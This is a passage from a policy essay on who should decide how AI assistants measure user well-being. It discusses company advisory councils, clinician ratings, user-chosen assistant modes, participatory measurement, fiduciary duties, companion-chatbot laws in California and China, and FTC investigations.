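In early March OpenAI postponed the launch, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. By the end of the month it had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, gives several reasons. Engineers had found it hard to train a model to write erotica without also producing illegal scenarios. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw a "relatively small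 upside" for the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported in September that there was still no launch date and the old restrictions still applied.

The council may have helped stop the project, but its unanimous advice wasn't enough by itself, since OpenAI still planned to go ahead after hearing it. If the technology had worked and investors had expected large profits, the same advice might have changed nothing. The public learnt of the advice only because someone told a newspaper. OpenAI could easily fix that by publishing the council's formal advice along with its own reasons whenever it rejects the advice.

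Giving the council a veto would have drawbacks too. Nobody elected its members either, and the company chose them. Experts who spend their working lives with people in distress may give too little weight to adults who would use an erotic chatbot harmlessly.

The council appears to have influenced how OpenAI builds its features more than whether it builds them. OpenAI had consulted individual members on which parental controls to build first and on how to word alerts to the parents of a teenager in distress. But an outside auditor, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reported in October 2026 that these alerts often weren't sent. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, and received no alerts.

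Meta has gone further than OpenAI by giving outsiders some binding power. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, can order Meta to restore or remove a post. The board can only recommend changes to the rules, though Meta must respond publicly. In January 2025 Meta rewrote its rules on hateful conduct without consulting the board, which later criticized it for acting hastily. A welfare board with similar powers could overturn the score of a single conversation, but the company could still change what the score measures.

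Even fully independent experts wouldn't all give the same answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians helped the company improve ChatGPT's replies to people showing signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed over 1,800 replies agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

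That is less agreement than it sounds, because people often agree by chance. Suppose two clinicians each approve 70% of replies, but their judgements are unrelated. They will both approve 49% and both reject 9%, so they will agree 58% of the time. Agreement of 71% is then about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and 77% is a little under half. These conversations were also about mental health emergencies, for which clinicians have training and guidelines, whereas no accepted guideline covers a fifth question about a text message.

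Expert judgment is still useful when experts disagree. Despite their disagreements, the clinicians judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. But when they disagree, someone has to choose between their views, and OpenAI does. It defined the problem, wrote the detailed guides to good and bad replies, collected the data, trained the model and measured the result, while outside experts reviewed the definitions and rated replies.

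Outsiders can sometimes catch problems the experts missed. OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a user who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. In it, ChatGPT encourages human connection, then asks what makes conversations with ChatGPT feel easier or better. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* pointed out that this invites the user to keep talking and to compliment the chatbot. (The columnist, Casey Newton, disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) Newton could make this criticism only because OpenAI had published the reply.

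### The users themselves

In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argue that when governments and other institutions promote people's welfare, they should promote it as those people conceive it. This view, which they call "pragmatic subjectivism", is about how institutions should act, not what welfare is, so even someone who believes that knowledge is good for everyone, whether or not they value it, can accept it. Haybron and Tiberius want institutions to go by what people value for their own lives rather than simply satisfy their preferences. This excludes passing cravings and many wishes about other people.

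Their reasons seem to apply to a company at least as well as to a government. Both have a lot of power over people whose values they may not share, but citizens can vote a government out. The principle also explains why the best reply to the late-night user may depend on who that user is. Suppose a candid version of an assistant raises users' trust in their own judgement by 0.2 and lowers their calm by 0.1. A user who gives trust and calm weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gains 0.11 overall, while one who gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8 loses 0.04.

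A company could offer different users different versions of its assistant. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues propose something like this. Companies would keep their ordinary assistants but also offer at least one mode optimized and tested for long-term well-being. Users would choose the assistant's role. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it or switch modes. Companies would also have to disclose what each mode is optimized for and repeat the same tests after major updates.

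This would give users a real choice, but only among options the company sets. The company would still define what "coach" means, collect the data, train the model and decide when to change it. The disclosures are probably the most valuable part of the proposal, because they would help outsiders audit all this.

Laukkonen and colleagues also want the company to have less control over the menu of options. They call for "user-authored" flourishing, in which people and communities decide what an assistant should help them become. Other organisations would supply values to add to a company's model. For example, a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and a community that disliked a package could copy it and write its own version. Independent auditors would check whether an assistant followed its advertised values. Laukkonen and colleagues call this "polycentric",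 meaning that many legitimate bodies share the oversight.

They go too far in arguing that any central attempt to define the good life inevitably becomes paternalistic or authoritarian because so much depends on local knowledge. England's health service uses a single set of quality-of-life weights, which may have faults but isn't authoritarian. A market in values also wouldn't remove commercial interests, since a seller of well-being packages would want renewals just as much as OpenAI does. And users can't easily leave a package if they have to leave years of conversations and memories behind.

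Both proposals also depend on people making a choice, and most people keep the default. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea showed this in 2001 at an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Far more of them saved than when they had to sign up, and many kept the contribution rate and investments the company had picked. If few users open the settings, whoever chooses an assistant's default mode sets the measure for nearly everyone. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults, labels and framing can still steer people, and want someone to audit those too.

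People also don't always know what will be good for them. The late-night user might choose the coach at breakfast and switch to the concierge at midnight, just when the coach would be useful. Anderson and colleagues let users switch like this, which protects their freedom but weakens coach mode. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme for online gambling is stricter. People who sign up are barred from all licensed gambling sites for at least six months and can't cancel early. The gambler decides whether to join, and the sites that would profit from a change of mind have no say. An assistant could offer a much milder version, in which a request to leave coach mode takes effect the next morning.

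User choice works worst for people in a crisis. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may turn off the mode they would want when well. Part of OpenAI's answer is to let people choose in advance. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify if the user seems to need support. OpenAI says it developed the feature with guidance from its clinicians and the Expert Council, and that a human reviews each notification before it goes out, usually within an hour if nothing delays it. The feature respects users' wishes but doesn't help people who never named a contact, including those with nobody to name.

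### The public and the people affected

The main reason to consult the public about how to measure well-being is that the answer may depend on values as well as facts. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that many findings in this field are "mixed claims", because they state an empirical regularity about something that researchers can define only by making a value judgement. For example, whether "heavy use of chatbots lowers well-being" is true depends on the facts, but also on whether well-being means being less lonely, being satisfied or having friends.

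Alexandrova thinks scientists can still make such claims, but should state their value judgements openly, check whether the finding would hold under different ones, and consult the people concerned where it wouldn't. Without such claims, researchers couldn't tell anyone what matters about chatbots. For example, the benefit that Zhao and colleagues found from two weeks without AI appears when the measure is loneliness, but not when it is broader well-being. That gives people a choice of measure to discuss before anyone turns the finding into a target.

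Alexandrova and the economist Mark Fabian go beyond consultation in *Democratising Measurement* (2022). They argue that researchers should develop measures of well-being jointly with the people they measure. They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship. Academics, the charity's staff and people who had been through financial hardship worked out together what it means to thrive in it. Those who had been through it knew things the others could only guess, such as what it is like to apply for help.

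A company could do the same with people who have been stuck in loops of asking for reassurance. They might tell it that calm at the end of a chat means little, and that it should measure whether they can put the phone down. But a measure that suits them may not suit a user learning Spanish, and a company comparing two versions of its assistant across millions of people needs some common scale. Working with users is also slow, and the company can bias the result by choosing whom to invite. It would help if a charity or a university ran the process and published the measure before anyone used it to score a model.

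When the companies themselves have sought public input, they have asked more about assistants' behaviour than about users' welfare. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. Laukkonen and colleagues report that a model trained on the resulting constitution showed less social bias than before and did equally well on standard tests. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. One of the others was that the assistant should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, and in 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respecting disability rights to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

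That change is real but small, and Anthropic decided which of the public's ideas to adopt. A representative sample also includes few people from small groups. If one person in a hundred has a certain condition, about ten of the 1,000 participants will have it. A principle they propose may win a vote, as the one on disability did, but only if enough other people agree with it. This is a good reason to combine surveys of the whole public with measures that affected people help to write.

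OpenAI ran a larger exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec and changed parts of the document where the two differed. It rejected some proposals because of the risks, including one to allow erotica. Two months after OpenAI published the results, Altman announced the erotic mode. The Expert Council opposed it three months later, and OpenAI finally shelved it after investors had also lost interest. Some of the public had asked for erotica and the experts objected to it, so consulting more people won't necessarily settle which measure an assistant should optimize.

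### What a duty of loyalty would change

The law imposes a duty of loyalty on some people who know more than those they serve, such as doctors and solicitors. They must not use the relationship against their clients' interests. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that many online companies should owe similar duties to their users, because the companies invite users to trust them and users can't see what happens to their personal information. He called such companies "information fiduciaries". Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), proposing a duty that would forbid companies to use people's data, or design products, in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust them.

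The idea fits an assistant better than it fits most websites, because people tell an assistant about their illnesses and marriages and ask it what to do. A court also wouldn't need a full theory of welfare to apply the idea. It could use a test close to the definition of a self-serving redefinition, asking whether the company chose a version of the assistant because users returned more often, despite having evidence that the version made them worse off.

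Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposed duty of loyalty to users in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2019. They argued that directors of American companies usually owe loyalty to shareholders, so a company that also owed loyalty to its users would have to betray one group whenever the two groups' interests conflicted. They also feared that the duty would make companies look trustworthy without changing their business models, and would distract lawmakers from stronger measures such as breaking the companies up. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would come first.

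Balkin seems right about the conflict of duties, but Khan and Pozen's second worry is harder to answer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of others the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this balance, so the late-night user can't. A duty of loyalty would achieve more if users, or a regulator acting for them, could enforce it.

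### Rules for companion chatbots

Lawmakers have started with narrower rules. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot isn't human if users might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

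From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Operators therefore don't choose this part of the measure, but the figure is hard to interpret. It could rise because a chatbot has become better at noticing distress or because it has begun to cause more. Legislators removed a restriction in an earlier version of the bill on unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, so the law deals with emergencies and leaves companies free to decide what they optimize the rest of the time.

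China has gone further. Its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025, and final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft limited the goals companies could design for, forbidding them to aim at replacing social interaction or creating addiction. It also required them to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when someone showed signs of addiction, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. Such rules might well help the late-night user, but they would also require a company to monitor that user's emotional state, and the Chinese government can demand much of the information companies hold.

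### Holding companies to what they claim

US law imposes no general duty of loyalty on AI assistants, but it has long banned unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Suppose a company sells a mode as "trained for your long-term well-being" but picks each version by how many people return the next day. The Federal Trade Commission could treat that as deception without deciding what well-being is.

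The commission could now examine such claims as part of an existing investigation. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in October 2026 the commission confirmed it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. The investigation is mainly about safety, and the commission hasn't accused either company of misleading people about their welfare. But the power to demand internal documents matters for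 any measure, because it means a regulator doesn't have to wait for a leak. Outsiders learnt how Facebook had protected its interaction score only because information leaked.

A side effect of this kind of law is that cautious companies will prefer to make vague claims, or none. A promise to reduce users' regret after three months is easier to disprove than a statement like OpenAI's "our goals are aligned with yours". The disclosure rule that Anderson and colleagues propose would help if governments made it compulsory, because every company would then have to make a claim specific enough to check.

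### When a government has its own interest

Governments also have their own reasons to prefer one measure of welfare over another. As Laukkonen and colleagues note, Chinese law requires generative AI to align with "core socialist values", which the Communist Party defines. If an assistant helped a user decide to join a banned church, it could do well by the user's own idea of a good life but badly by the state's. Democratic governments have such reasons too. Britain, for example, changed what it would pay for a year of healthy life as part of a trade deal.

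A government might also favor life satisfaction out of self-interest. If an assistant persuaded unemployed people to expect less, they would report higher life satisfaction even without finding jobs, and this might improve the government's chances of re-election.

Argentina's inflation figures show what can happen when the people who define and collect a measure also benefit from it. In 2007 the government replaced senior staff at the national statistics office, and for years afterwards the office reported much lower inflation than independent economists did. Low figures made the government look competent and reduced what it owed on inflation-linked bonds. The government also fined economists who published their own estimates. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices from the internet and found inflation more than twice the official rate.

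Cavallo could do that because the supermarkets displayed their prices publicly. Nobody can look up how the late-night user is sleeping, so a researcher who distrusted an official well-being score would have to find users and ask them. The researcher could still do this without anyone's permission, provided the government doesn't punish people for publishing the answers.
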